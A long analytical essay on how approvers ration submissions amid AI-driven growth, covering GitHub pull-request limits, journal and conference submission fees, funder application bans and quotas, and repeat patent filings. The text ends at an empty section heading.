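Since June 2026, GitHub has let projects set a quota on code contributions, which limits how many pull requests each person without permission to change the code directly may have open in the project at once. Someone who reaches the limit must close a pull request, or have one accepted, before opening another. Drafts, which are not yet up for review, don't count, and maintainers can list trusted contributors who may exceed the limit. Pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit, so running more agents does not raise it.

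Unlike arXiv's limit of two papers a month, a limit on open items adjusts to the speed of the reviewers, so maintainers don't have to estimate their capacity in advance. If a project allows each contributor two open pull requests and takes ten days on average to decide on one, a contributor can get at most about one decision every five days. If the reviewers fall behind and take twenty days, the maximum drops to about one every ten days.

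The limit does not penalize contributors for rejected pull requests. A rejection immediately frees a place, so a contributor can keep trying indefinitely, only more slowly, and a quick rejection lets the next attempt in sooner. Contributors can also withdraw a pull request and replace it with another, which wastes the effort of any reviewer who had started reading. The benefit has to come mainly from contributors choosing what to send first, as GitHub expects them to do.

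There is little evidence that pull request limits help. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes three maintainers who welcome the feature. One, from the AI-agent project AutoGPT, says it has "helped us want to review pull requests again". Another, from Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says it lets the project keep accepting outside work at a volume it can handle. GitHub selected these favourable comments about its own product, and they come with no figures from before and after the limits were introduced. GitHub also reports that developers now merge over 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023. These figures count only pull requests that somebody accepted, so they give little indication of how many bad ones reviewers had to reject.

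GitHub acknowledges that the limit applies to each project separately, so a user who may have two pull requests open in any one project can have 1,000 open across 500 projects. No single maintainer would see anything unusual. GitHub says it is exploring controls that work across projects, such as limits on a user's overall rate. It also plans a similar limit on issues, the public posts in which people report problems. That limit would cover most of curl's vulnerability reports, which have arrived as issues since October.

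A limit per person also does not limit how many people submit, as arXiv found. Stenberg reported in his weekly email of 24 October that curl had cut its limit that month to two pull requests per contributor, after a steep rise in those made with AI help. Six weeks later he described a new wave of eager helpers, and the project had accepted code from more people than in any previous year. He welcomes them, but says he now spends more time reviewing. The limit may have improved what each person sends, but he gives no measure of that.

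### Tests that run before anyone looks

In January 2026, junk reports were exhausting curl's security team, but pull requests caused no such trouble because they were checked automatically. Every proposed change goes through about 200 automated jobs that build the code in various ways and test it, and Stenberg saw no need for anyone to spend time on a change until it had passed them all. Code that fails these checks therefore uses some computing time but doesn't need a maintainer's attention.

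Vulnerability reports have no equivalent, because they are prose arguments about what an attacker could do, and no program can reliably reject a bad one. The nearest thing is a *reproducer*, a script that triggers the problem, which AI tools now often supply. Running it can show that curl misbehaves, but a person must still judge whether the misbehaviour endangers anyone. Most of the disagreement is now about that judgement, as the 36 ordinary bugs in Anthropic's batch of 45 suggest.

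Tests save reviewers work only if many bad changes fail them and the contributors then give up. An agent keeps revising its code until the tests pass, and it can run many of them on its user's machine before submitting anything, so a person sees the change only after it has passed every check. The tests still ensure that the code builds and does what they require, but they no longer reduce the number of changes people must read.

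The rise in AI-assisted pull requests at curl fits this pattern. By October, Stenberg was complaining about uneven quality and long machine-written explanations, and he suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their agents had made. No automated job checks for such understanding. AI reviewers, which curl was already using by May, help check proposed changes, but a maintainer still approves every contribution by hand.

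## Journals and conferences: what a submission fee can and cannot sort

No automatic test can show whether a research paper is good, so journals rely on editors and reviewers to read it. Authors often know which of their papers are weak but have little reason to hold those back when submitting is free, so a fee might discourage them from submitting weak papers.

In *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021) worked out when a submission fee sorts good papers from bad ones. In their model, an author knows whether their paper is good or bad. Publishing it is worth B in a top journal and a smaller amount, b, in a lower one. The top journal accepts good papers with probability P_h and bad ones with a smaller probability P_l. The lower journal accepts everything, including papers the top journal has rejected. Submission is *honest* if authors send good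 papers to the top journal and bad ones straight to the lower one.

Suppose publication is worth B in the top journal and b in the lower one, and a paper has probability P of acceptance at the top journal. An author who tries the top journal first can expect PB + (1 − P)b, while one who goes straight to the lower journal gets b. Trying the top journal first therefore gains P(B − b), which is positive for any paper with a chance there, so everyone does it when submitting is free. If B = 10 and b = 2, the gain is 4 for a good paper with P_h = 0.5 and 0.8 for a bad one with P_l = 0.1.

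### Three ways to get honest submission

The top journal can charge a fee C for every submission. Authors then submit honestly if

P_h(B − b) > C > P_l(B − b),

which in the example means a fee between 0.8 and 4. A lower fee deters nobody, and a higher one keeps the good papers away too.

A second method is to make it costly to resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere, which amounts to a rejection penalty. If resubmitting costs c_r, an author who tries the top journal expects PB + (1 − P)(b − c_r). This exceeds b when P is greater than c_r / (B − b + c_r), so submission is honest if

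P_h > c_r / (B − b + c_r) > P_l.

In the example, the rejection penalty c_r must be above 0.89. It has no upper limit, because an author would abandon a rejected paper rather than accept a penalty above 2 to publish it in a journal worth 2. Journals could impose such a penalty by publishing the reviews of papers they reject, or by refusing papers resubmitted too soon after a rejection. Tiokhin and colleagues acknowledge ethical concerns about methods that delay the release of findings.

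The third method allows each paper only one submission, to one journal. The author must then choose between a chance of B and a certain b, and chooses honestly if

BP_h > b > BP_l.

In the example this is 5 > 2 > 1, so the limit works without any fee. But the top journal still rejects half of the good papers, and no other journal can then take them.

Authors who submit good papers lose different amounts under the three methods. The table shows the average value of a good paper to its author when each method is set just high enough to deter bad papers.

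| Method | Works in the example if | Average value of a good paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 6.0 |
| Fee | C is between 0.8 and 4 | 5.2 |
| Cost of resubmitting | c_r is above 0.89 | 5.6 |
| One submission per paper | always | 5.0 |

Of these measures, the burden of resubmitting harms good papers least, because half of them never face it. The fee takes more from them, but the journal can spend the money on reviewing, whereas nobody gains from a delayed or unpublished paper. A journal can also raise its fee as the prize grows. It can't adjust the one-submission limit in this way, and with these chances the limit works only if B is between 4 and 20.

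### Where the sorting fails

All three methods depend on the top journal being able to tell good papers from bad ones. Suppose it accepts both kinds 30% of the time. Submitting there then has an expected gain of 2.4 for either kind, so a fee below 2.4 deters neither and a fee above 2.4 deters both. The other two conditions fail in the same way, since each requires P_h to be greater than P_l. The range of fees that work is (P_h − P_l)(B − b) wide. If the chances are 32% and 28%, the fee must fall between 2.24 and 2.56, and a journal that doesn't know B is unlikely to set one that works. Many borderline papers are probably this hard to tell apart, since the second NeurIPS committee rejected half of the papers the first had accepted.

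Sorting is still possible when good and bad papers have the same chance of acceptance, if bad papers take more work to submit. For example, Tiokhin and colleagues suggest that weak research may be harder to present as compelling. Generative AI probably reduces that difference, because it can write up a weak result as fluently as a strong one. Sorting is also possible if a bad paper is worth less to its author once published, which could happen if other researchers check papers in top journals closely and expose the errors.

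The model also assumes that authors know how good their papers are. An author who wrongly believes a bad paper has a 50% chance of acceptance will pay any fee up to 4, and the survey Lawford cites suggests such overconfidence is common. Authors also differ in how much they need the publication. If a job depends on it and B is above 42, even a 10% chance of acceptance is worth more than 4. Any fee high enough to stop this author's bad paper would therefore also stop everyone else's good ones.

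Papers that took almost no work are a particular problem for methods that don't charge in advance. Suppose an author generates a bad paper in an afternoon and could get only 0.5 for it elsewhere. If only one submission is allowed, the author still tries the top journal, because a 10% chance of 10 is worth 1. A cost of resubmitting doesn't deter the author either, because the author can drop the paper after a rejection. A fee of 1 does, because trying the top journal first gains the author only 0.95 over submitting elsewhere directly. To deter this author as effectively as the fee, a penalty for rejection would have to affect the author's other work, as some research funders' bans on unsuccessful applicants do.

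### What economics journals charge

Economics has long used submission fees, so it is the best place to compare the model with practice. Fourie's *The Price of Submission* reports a July 2026 census of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers. Of these, 113 charged a fee, including 34 of the top fifty and one of the bottom fifty. The median fee was $143. Most of the journals counted as free were classified that way because an automated search found no fee. A second search of 146 journals disagreed in only five cases about whether a fee existed.

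This pattern fits the model. The fee needed to deter bad papers rises with B − b, and the gap between a journal and the author's next choice is presumably widest at the top. But leading journals may also charge because authors will tolerate it, and whether a journal charges also depends on its publisher. In the census, Elsevier charges at 34% of its journals and Wiley at 32%, compared with 7% at Taylor & Francis and 3% at Springer Nature.

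The fees look too small to deter many people by themselves. If a paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a $143 fee deters submission only when publishing there instead of in the next journal down is worth less than about $2,900. Anyone whose promotion depends on the paper would probably value the difference at more than that. Fees have been rising, however. Of 29 journals that charged in the same currency in both 2019 and 2026, 23 had raised the fee and one had lowered it, though Fourie did not adjust for inflation.

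Fourie also warns that a fee selects the papers whose authors most value the attempt. These are the best papers only if authors who value the attempt more also tend to have better work.

### Waiting as a price

Authors may send a paper to only one economics journal at a time, so each attempt also costs them months of waiting. Fourie's model treats this delay as part of the price. Let δ be the share of a publication's value that remains after the wait. Trying the top journal then gains

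δ(b + P(B − b)) − b,

because the wait reduces the value of the top publication and also that of the fallback, which the author could have had at once. In the earlier example, a wait that costs 10% of the value (δ = 0.9) lowers the fee needed to deter bad papers from 0.8 to 0.52. If the wait costs 30%, bad papers are no longer worth submitting even without a fee, while good ones still gain 2.2.

A journal with no fee can therefore still deter authors by making them wait a long time for a decision. A journal that speeds up its reviews, perhaps with the help of AI, will therefore attract more weak papers unless it raises its fee. Tiokhin and colleagues make the same point about formatting rules and other irritations, which discourage authors from submitting papers with little chance of acceptance. Software can now reformat a paper in seconds, so formatting rules deter authors less than they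 did. Waiting also does little to deter someone who wrote a paper in an afternoon, because they lose almost nothing by the delay.

The timing of the payment matters too. Many open-access journals charge only for the papers they accept. In the example, a charge of 3 on acceptance leaves a bad paper's author with a 10% chance of gaining 5, so it is still worth submitting when submission is free. Refunding the fee when an editor rejects a paper without review gives the largest discount to the weakest papers. If editors reject 60% of weak papers and 10% of strong ones without review, a $143 fee costs the weak ones $57 on average and the strong ones $129.

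### Where the deterred papers go

A fee that shortens one journal's queue may lengthen another's. In Tiokhin and colleagues' model, a fee saves reviewing work because authors with bad papers skip the top journal and the lower one accepts their papers at once. In practice, authors can often switch to a journal of similar standing that doesn't charge, which then needs as many reviews as the first would have. Lower journals also reject papers, which are then submitted elsewhere.

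Fourie shows how much this matters with a chain of five journals. If a rejected author tries the next journal with probability r, and every attempt before the last fails, one paper generates

1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴

submissions on average. That is 1.94 when half of the rejected authors continue and 5 when all of them do. A fee reduces the total only if authors stop sooner, skip a journal they would otherwise have tried, or move to journals that use fewer reviews. Nobody knows how often they do. The census shows what journals charge but not where the discouraged papers went, and Fourie suggests that journals' own records from before and after a change of fee could answer the question.

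If all comparable journals charged a fee, authors would have no free equivalent to switch to. Bergstrom and Gross analyse an extreme case that shows how much reviewing this could save. They assume that authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try an unlimited number of equally good journals. Every paper worth submitting then gets published eventually, and the risk of rejection serves only to deter people from submitting weaker papers. If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, the weakest paper still worth submitting has a 20% chance at each journal and needs five submissions on average. If every journal doubled the cost, that paper would have a 40% chance and need two and a half submissions on average, and the journals would publish the same papers with less reviewing.

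Bergstrom and Gross doubt that a journal acting alone could do this. They conjecture that a higher fee would drive away strong authors, who can expect to succeed at a rival, and attract weak ones, who benefit most from thinner competition. They have not modelled this formally. Economics is a partial counterexample, since its leading journals charge fees and remain at the top. But most of their closest rivals charge too, so the census doesn't show what happens to a journal that charges alone.

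### How noisy review invites more papers

Bergstrom and Gross describe a feedback loop between noisy reviewing and weak submissions, which is easier to follow with invented numbers. A journal has room for 20 papers, and authors submit if their chance of acceptance is at least 20%. There are 25 strong papers, 30 middling ones and 45 weak ones. While reviewing is accurate, the journal accepts 80% of the strong papers, which fills its 20 places. A middling paper would have a 15% chance, so its author doesn't submit it.

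Suppose the random error in reviewers' scores almost triples. More strong papers fall below the standard by bad luck, so the journal has to lower the standard to fill its pages. This makes middling papers well worth submitting, and all 30 arrive. The journal then raises its standard until it accepts 50% of the strong papers and 25% of the middling ones, which again fills 20 places. It receives 55 submissions instead of 25, and more than a third of what it publishes is middling. The extra reviewing makes the scores even noisier, and some of the 45 weak papers may become worth submitting too.

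Bergstrom and Gross think the loop is unlikely to run until everyone submits everything, a milder conclusion than the sharp collapse in Liu and Tan's model. But they expect it to prolong temporary surges. After a surge, reviewing is still noisy, so submissions stay high for a while and keep reviewers overloaded. They suggest this as one possible reason reviewers have remained hard to find since the pandemic.

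The loop can also work in an approver's favour. If a fee meant that authors needed at least a 30% chance of acceptance to make submitting worthwhile, instead of 20%, about ten of the middling authors would stay away, leaving 45 submissions. With fewer papers to read, reviewers would make smaller errors, and more of the middling authors would then drop out. Better reviewing has the same effect without a fee. In *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2022), Zhang, Yu and colleagues found in simulations that using more than three reviewers per paper rarely helps, while making each review more accurate often helps a great deal. They also found that limiting how often authors may resubmit a paper reduces the work of reviewing, though sometimes only slightly.

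Editors can also reject more papers without sending them to reviewers. In Bergstrom and Gross's model with a single journal, this benefits authors, readers and reviewers, as long as the editor's judgement is reasonably good. But journals share reviewers. Each journal gets the full benefit of a review it requests, while tiring the reviewer also harms the others, so they all send out too many papers for review.

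### A conference that charges for the second paper

The 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held jointly with its European counterpart ECAI, introduced a fee aimed at people who submit many papers. IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) set the fee at $100 for each submission to the main, survey and special tracks, but exempted papers whose authors appeared on no other submission to the conference.

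The rule makes the second paper the most expensive to submit. An author working alone pays nothing for one paper and $200 for two, because the first paper loses its exemption. A third adds $100. If each extra paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, the second is worth submitting only if acceptance is worth more than $4,000 to the author, and the third only if it is worth more than $2,000. Co-authors can split the fees, so each often pays less.

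The conference received 6,342 full submissions in 2026 and accepted 858, according to GI's *IJCAI 2026* (2026), a daily report by the German Informatics Society. It received 5,404 in 2025 and 5,651 in 2024, according to the listing site *Conference Information*. Submissions rose by 17% from 2025 to 2026, the year the fee began.

The rise doesn't show that the fee failed. ECAI may have brought in papers that would otherwise have gone to a separate conference, and the 2026 total includes demonstrations and a journal track, which were exempt from the fee and may not be in the earlier totals. Without the fee, the rise might have been larger. The programme chair, Diego Calvanese, said at the opening that the fee had helped to limit submissions, but he didn't estimate how many papers it had kept away. Submissions fell by 4% in 2025 without a fee, so one year's change is weak evidence either way.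 Comparing submissions per author before and after the fee would be more informative, because the rule is meant to change that number.

IJCAI promised to spend all the fee income on its reviewers, which could improve reviewing even if the fee deters nobody. IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits* sets out Gold, Silver and Bronze tiers, with Gold for those who finished every stage on time and took on extra reviews. If half of all submissions had paid, the fee would have raised only about $317,000, or $17 per review at three reviews a paper. Bergstrom and Gross note that modest payments have sped up reviewing in recent trials, but warn that reviewers who used to volunteer may decide their work is worth more than the payment.

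### Authors who cannot pay

The main objection to fees is that the same sum burdens some authors much more than others. Fourie cites a 2023 study by Oldford, Fiset and Armenakyan, which found that submission fees in accounting and finance narrow the choice of journals for authors with fewer resources.

This is unfair, and it also makes the fee worse at sorting papers. Suppose the top journal in the earlier example charges 2, well within the range that works. That might feel like 6 to an author without a grant, who would gain only 4 by submitting a good paper. It might feel like 0.67 to a rich laboratory, which would gain 0.8 by submitting a bad one. The journal then loses good papers from poor authors and still receives bad ones from rich authors. Tiokhin and colleagues also expect better-funded scientists to send more low-quality work to top journals for this reason.

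Journals usually respond by offering waivers. Fourie found waivers for authors in low-income countries at 88 journals and student rates at 18. These help, but a waiver based on country doesn't help an unfunded researcher in a rich country. It also removes the deterrent for everyone it covers, including authors with weak papers. A reduced fee can preserve the deterrent. If the author without a grant paid a third of the normal fee, it would feel like 2, and the author would again submit only good papers. But journals cannot easily tell what an author can afford.

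A refund after the decision doesn't help authors who could afford the fee eventually but don't have the money when they submit. Fourie points out that a journal could instead collect the fee later, whatever the decision, which would preserve the deterrent as long as the journal could make rejected authors pay.

IJCAI's exemption depends on the number of papers, not income, so a poor author with a single paper pays nothing if the co-authors have no other submissions. But a doctoral student's only paper is not exempt if the supervisor's name is on another submission. The student may then have to pay the $100, depending on the supervisor's budget.

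## Research grants: quotas and penalties for rejection

Submission fees suit research grants badly because applicants need money. Some public funders have instead limited how often researchers may apply, or restricted those whose applications are repeatedly rejected. Researchers apply under their own names, usually through an employer, so they can't escape a penalty as easily as banned curl reporters, who could open new accounts.

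Applications are rising fast. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports that applications to 12 funders grew by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The growth ranged from 14% for one British fellowship to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Weak applications to the EU scheme have also become harder to spot. The share falling below its quality threshold dropped from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the RoRI study, think AI has played a significant part but have not shown how large a part.

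### From a ban to one application a year

In March 2009, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) announced a 12-month ban on applications from anyone who, over the previous two years, had three or more proposals ranked in the bottom half of a panel's list and a success rate below 25%. Physics World's *UK research council backtracks on funding ban* reports that the rule would have excluded up to 250 researchers, about 10% of applicants.

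Researchers were especially angry that the ban would count proposals they had sent before the rule existed. A retroactive penalty removes people from the queue, but it cannot make them more selective about proposals they have already sent. After more than 1,900 people signed a petition, EPSRC made two concessions. The rule would start in 2010 without counting earlier failures, and restricted researchers could still submit one application during the 12 months, which made the penalty for rejection a quota. EPSRC also emailed a warning to anyone who was one low-ranked proposal away from restriction, according to its *Unsuccessful applicants and resubmissions*.

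Reviewers' errors could also trigger the penalty. The table shows the chance of restriction for three hypothetical researchers, assuming that the outcomes of their proposals are independent. A strong researcher's proposal has a 30% chance of ranking in the bottom half and a 50% chance of being funded. These chances are 50% and 30% for an average researcher, and 80% and 10% for a weak one.

| Researcher | Three proposals in two years | Six proposals in two years |
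|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3% | 8% |
| Average | 13% | 37% |
| Weak | 51% | 88% |

Among researchers who apply often, the rule restricts most of the weak ones, but also more than a third of the average ones. Half of all proposals will always rank in the bottom half, so the rule would keep restricting people even if AI improved every proposal.

### What followed at EPSRC

Proposals to EPSRC fell 35%, from 5,052 in 2008–09 to 3,263 in 2009–10. EPSRC credits the policy, although it took effect on 1 April 2010, after the fall. The announcement may have made researchers cautious a year early. EPSRC also refuses uninvited resubmissions of rejected proposals, a separate restriction that a senior figure at University College London complained about in 2011.

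*Research council bucks trend on funding success* (Jump, 2011) reported that applications fell by a further 24% to 2,568 in 2010–11, the first year under the rule. The success rate rose from 30% to 36%, which EPSRC's spokesman credited to the new measures. These figures imply that EPSRC funded about 920 proposals, down from about 1,010 the year before, although it distributed 6% more money. The success rate rose because applications fell faster than awards. The drop in applications saved applicants and reviewers some wasted work, but the higher success rate doesn't show that EPSRC funded better research.

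The restricted researchers can hardly account for the whole fall of about 800 applications. Even if EPSRC had restricted all 250 people it first had in mind, each would have had to submit three fewer applications than the year before. The number restricted in the first year was probably smaller, because earlier failures did not count. Most of the fall must therefore have come from people who applied less to avoid the penalty, or from something unrelated to it.

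Ian Walmsley of Oxford called it an "open question" whether the policy had caused the rise in EPSRC's success rate, because Oxford's applications had gone down at all the research councils. But success rates were falling at other councils, so a general decline in applications does not fully explain EPSRC's rise. David Price of University College London thought the policy had deterred as many strong researchers as weak ones, while another university leader, who was not named, thought it had deterred the right people. None of the three gave figures.

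EPSRC received 3,259 proposals in 2016–17, almost exactly as many as in the year before the rule took effect. The rule may have prevented growth, but by EPSRC's own count it did not keep proposals below that earlier level. EPSRC paused the rule in May 2023 while moving to a new application system, and it was still paused in February 2026.

### Why a ban can keep up with the prize

The economist Azrieli (2024), in *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests*, compares a ban with a fixed cost of applying. Each researcher in the model has one new idea per round and knows how good it is. Funding is worth V to the researcher, and a rejection costs C in wasted effort. Since C is lost only on rejection, like a deposit, applying is worthwhile when the approval chance a satisfies

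a > C / (C + V).

As V grows, this threshold falls towards zero and everyone applies. A fixed fee has the same weakness.

Now suppose that a rejected applicant must sit out the next round. Rejection then also costs D, the value of the missed round, and the threshold becomes

a > (C + D) / (C + D + V).

An applicant who misses a round loses a chance to win V, so D grows in proportion to V when the prize is large. If a missed round is worth a tenth of the prize, the threshold never falls below 9%. The ban works like a deposit that rises automatically with the prize. A funder could in theory raise a fee with the prize too, but much of a grant's value comes from promotion and reputation, which the funder can't easily measure.

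The next table gives the thresholds from Azrieli's equilibrium condition, assuming that the funder can support 10% of all ideas and that researchers value the next round 97% as much as the current one. The ranges depend on how many ideas researchers keep back.

| Prize as a multiple of C | Lowest chance worth trying, no ban | Lowest chance worth trying, one-round ban |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 13–16% |
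| 100 | 1% | 9–10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

A ban also encourages weaker applications, because researchers who are still eligible face less competition while others sit out. Azrieli proves that the ban's deterrent effect outweighs this one when the prize is large enough, but not in every case. A very long ban removes most of the competition. If it lasts 50 rounds and every eligible researcher applies, only about 12% of researchers are eligible at any time. There is enough money to fund 10% of all researchers, so about 85% of applicants win and even a poor idea is worth submitting. In one of Azrieli's examples, a five-round ban deterred more weak ideas than a one-round ban, while a 50-round ban deterred fewer.

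The European Research Council (ERC) bases its bans on applicants' scores, a variant that Azrieli also analyses. Those who receive a C at the first stage cannot apply in the next two annual calls for the main grants, and those who receive a B must miss one. In April 2026, the ERC announced that it would lengthen each ban by a year, because advising applicants to consider whether their ideas were ready had only a limited effect, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). After protests from researchers, the ERC withdrew the longer bans for most grants 13 days later (ERC, 2026). Like EPSRC's first plan, the longer bans would have covered people who had already applied under milder rules.

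Price's complaint about strong researchers also has a counterpart in the model. Researchers who usually have good ideas lose more by missing a round, so they apply only when their chance of approval is higher. This is harmless if they hold back only their weaker ideas, but a ban also keeps out some excellent ideas because the researchers behind them were rejected in the previous round. When the ban deters weak applications, funding moves from the worst and best ideas towards middling ones. A funder that mainly wants to avoid waste should welcome this, but one that hopes for a few extraordinary discoveries may lose by it.

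The model makes some strong assumptions. The quality of each idea is independent of the researcher's previous ones, so nobody improves a rejected proposal and resubmits it. A researcher who sits out a round earns nothing in it, but a real one might apply to another funder, which would make the ban less severe. All researchers in the model value the future equally, but someone close to retirement has less to fear from a ban than someone starting out. Like a submission fee, a ban screens out weak work only if reviewers can recognise it. EPSRC's final rule was milder than Azrieli's ban, since a restricted researcher could still submit their best idea of the year.

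### A cap on universities

The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which funds environmental science in Britain, limited institutions instead of individuals. The share of proposals it funded had dropped to 10–13%, and it wanted 20%. In 2015, it began to cap the number of proposals from any university or research institute whose success rate was below 20%. It also cut the maximum size of a standard grant from £1.2 million to £800,000.

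According to NERC's *Discovery science*, the cap on an institution's proposals in each round is five times its average number of awards per round, calculated over six rounds, with a minimum of one. A university that won 6 awards from 48 proposals over six rounds, a success rate of 12.5%, could submit five proposals per round instead of its previous average of eight.

NERC reviewed the policy after two years and concluded that the success rate had risen to 20% because universities submitted fewer poor proposals. The review measured quality by the score NERC's panel gave each proposal. The table compares the round with the most proposals, in July 2014, with the latest round for which the review had results.

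| | July 2014 | July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals scoring 6 or below | 183 | 65 |
| Proposals scoring 7 or above | 150 | 126 |
| All proposals | 333 | 191 |
| Awards | 34 | 38 |
| Success rate | 10% | 20% |

The success rate alone is weak evidence of better proposals, because the cap allows an institution five proposals for each past award. If every institution submitted as many as the cap allowed and the number of awards stayed steady, about 20% of proposals would succeed even if universities chose them at random. NERC received 191 proposals, almost exactly five times the 38 awards, but the match is partly a coincidence because the cap did not limit every institution.

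The scores are better evidence. If universities had dropped proposals at random, about 105 of the remaining 191 would have scored 6 or below, but only 65 did. So the universities, or the researchers themselves, seem to have held back mostly weak work. This assumes the panels kept the same standards for two years. NERC itself worries that panels might inflate scores to help particular institutions, so it bases the caps on success rates instead. The review had no independent check of quality, such as a second panel scoring proposals from both periods without knowing their dates.

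NERC also surveyed 20 institutions, and 70% thought their proposals had improved, though they had chosen those proposals themselves. Only three reported a possible rise in their success rates, and most said it was too early to tell.

Proposals had already fallen to 250 in January 2015, after NERC announced the policy but before it introduced the limits. Universities had a reason to cut back early, because each failure could lower the success rate that NERC would use to set a later cap. July 2014 was also an unusually busy round, but a return to normal explains only a small part of the drop, since the two rounds before it had brought 310 and 305 proposals. The lower limit on grant size probably did little to raise the number of awards, since the average proposal still cost about £625,000.

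New investigators, who have not yet led a grant of this kind, sent 80 proposals in July 2014 and 26 in July 2016. They won 18 awards in the three rounds before the announcement and 19 in the three rounds after the cap began. On these small numbers, the cap did not reduce their share of the money, but many of them lost the chance to practise writing a proposal and get NERC's comments on it. Institutions also reported that their internal committees favoured safe projects over adventurous ones. NERC's review found no evidence that the riskiness of the proposed research had changed, but did not explain how it had assessed this.

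The cap did not keep the number of proposals down permanently. The rounds of July 2024 and January 2025 each brought over 20% more proposals than the average of the previous nine rounds. Institutions have no cap if their success rate is above 20% or they are applying for the first time. The caps are also slow to adjust. NERC based its 2025 caps on rounds from July 2021 to January 2024, so they did not reflect either of the record rounds.

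NERC could learn more from its own records by comparing institutions that just missed the 20% threshold with those that just met it. The two groups should be similar apart from the cap, so a difference in their later proposals would be much stronger evidence of the cap's effect than a change over time across all institutions.

### Six applications a year

Since 25 September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has accepted at most six applications per lead researcher in a calendar year. Resubmissions count towards the limit, but training and conference grants do not. The limit was a response to AI tools, which according to NIH (2025) had enabled some lead researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially written, but detecting these is much harder than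 counting applications, and Rees and Wilsdon consider the rule impossible to enforce.

If someone has 40 weak applications, each with an independent 3% chance of approval, the NIH quota of six lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 70% to 17%. A decision on one application doesn't free a place for another, as it does under GitHub's limit on open pull requests.

However, only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly*. Suppose the average applicant submits 1.5 a year and those above the limit submit nine. Holding those above the limit to six would remove only 2.6% of all applications. If everyone else used AI to submit six each, the total would quadruple without anyone breaking the rule. At its present level, the quota prevents extreme cases but cannot do much about a general rise.

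Applications for research project grants were already rising overall before the quota. They increased by 12.9% to 62,592 in fiscal year 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026), while awards fell by 20.5% to 8,161 and the success rate dropped from 18.5% to 13.0%. Fiscal 2025 ended five days after the quota began, so these figures provide a baseline and don't measure its effect. Success rates will be a poor test of the quota because they also depend on the number of awards. Even if applications had not grown, the fall in awards would have lowered the rate to 14.7%. A better test would be how many people submit exactly six applications, and whether applications from those who used to submit more now get better scores.

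A much tighter quota could in theory make researchers selective without any penalty for rejection. Azrieli considers a funder that can support a tenth of all ideas and lets each researcher apply only twice in 20 rounds. Patient researchers would save their two applications for their best ideas, and nearly everything submitted would deserve funding. But Azrieli doubts that a quota covering so many rounds is practical, and a young researcher who needs a grant this year cannot wait 20 rounds for their best idea.

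### Limiting people or limiting institutions

A quota on individuals lets researchers choose which of their own proposals to submit. They know the work best but may overrate it. This kind of quota also can't stop a university from sending many mediocre proposals by different people. Under an institutional quota, colleagues compare those proposals before the funder sees them, which in effect adds another approver. At some of the institutions NERC surveyed, a proposal could go forward only if internal reviewers expected it to score at least 8.

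This moves some of the work to universities instead of removing it. All 20 institutions in NERC's survey reported negative effects, including extra work for academics and research offices. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) cites an official review of peer review, which found that universities may use a lighter procedure than the funder, so the total burden can still fall. The same review reports anecdotal evidence that some universities are less experienced at selection and choose badly. A funder that counts only the applications it receives will miss both the internal work and any good proposals that a university wrongly held back.

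A cap based on past success is also harsh on small institutions, because luck matters more when there are few applications. Suppose a university capped at one application per round applies in all six rounds. NERC asks for a success rate of 20%, so the university needs two awards to escape the cap, because one gives it a rate of only 17%. Even if each application has a 20% chance, the university wins two or more awards only 34% of the time. Several institutions feared that they would never escape the cap. NERC does remove one source of bad luck by not counting applications that scored 9 or above and lost only in a random draw between equals.

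UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees both British councils, is now making more use of limits. In September 2026 it announced that it would work with research organisations to manage demand more actively where it expected many applications. Its rules allow limits on individuals or organisations, set as a flat number or in proportion to some measure, and in *Demand management for funding applications* UKRI promises to use the least intrusive tool that works. For a 2026 scheme to turn research into products, UKRI (2026) based each organisation's cap on the number of research staff it had entered in a national assessment in 2021. Rejections don't lower this kind of cap, so a run of them can't trap a small university under a low one. But this also means that an organisation has a reason to choose carefully only if it has more proposals than places.

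## Patents: an approver that cannot say a final no

Unlike EPSRC, which can refuse to read a rejected grant proposal a second time, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) must restart its examination of a rejected patent application each time the applicant pays the fees. Rejecting an application may therefore bring the office more work, whereas granting the patent usually closes the file.

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for up to 20 years. Each application contains *claims*, numbered statements of what the patent would cover, and an examiner should allow a claim only if what it covers is new and not obvious. A false approval is an invalid patent, whose owner can raise prices or demand licence fees for something the public already had.

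### How a rejected application stays alive

After a "final" rejection, an applicant can appeal, give up or try again. A *request for continued examination* reopens the same application for another fee. A *continuing application* is a new application that keeps the earlier one's filing date, so anything rivals have published since then does not count against it. The most common kind, a *continuation*, describes the same invention but can make different claims.

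The law doesn't limit the number of tries, but the 20-year patent term runs from the earliest filing date, so a continuing application filed ten years later can bring at most ten years of protection. Frakes and Wasserman (2015), in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*, report that repeat filings grew from 11% of all applications in 1980 to 40% in 2012.

This might affect the office's decisions because a rejected application can return and need another examination. Suppose the office rejects a bad application every time, and after each rejection the applicant returns with probability r. The office then examines it 1/(1 − r) times on average, which is 1.25 times if r is 20% and five times if r is 80%. Granting the patent at once or rejecting it with true finality would take one examination. An overworked office therefore avoids the most examinations by granting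 bad patents in fields where applicants are persistent.

An applicant who is granted a patent may still file again to seek further claims. About 80% of continuations follow an application that became a patent, according to USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). Granting patents more readily saves work mainly by preventing requests for continued examination, which applicants file almost only when the examiner has rejected every claim.

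### Grant rates before and after money ran short

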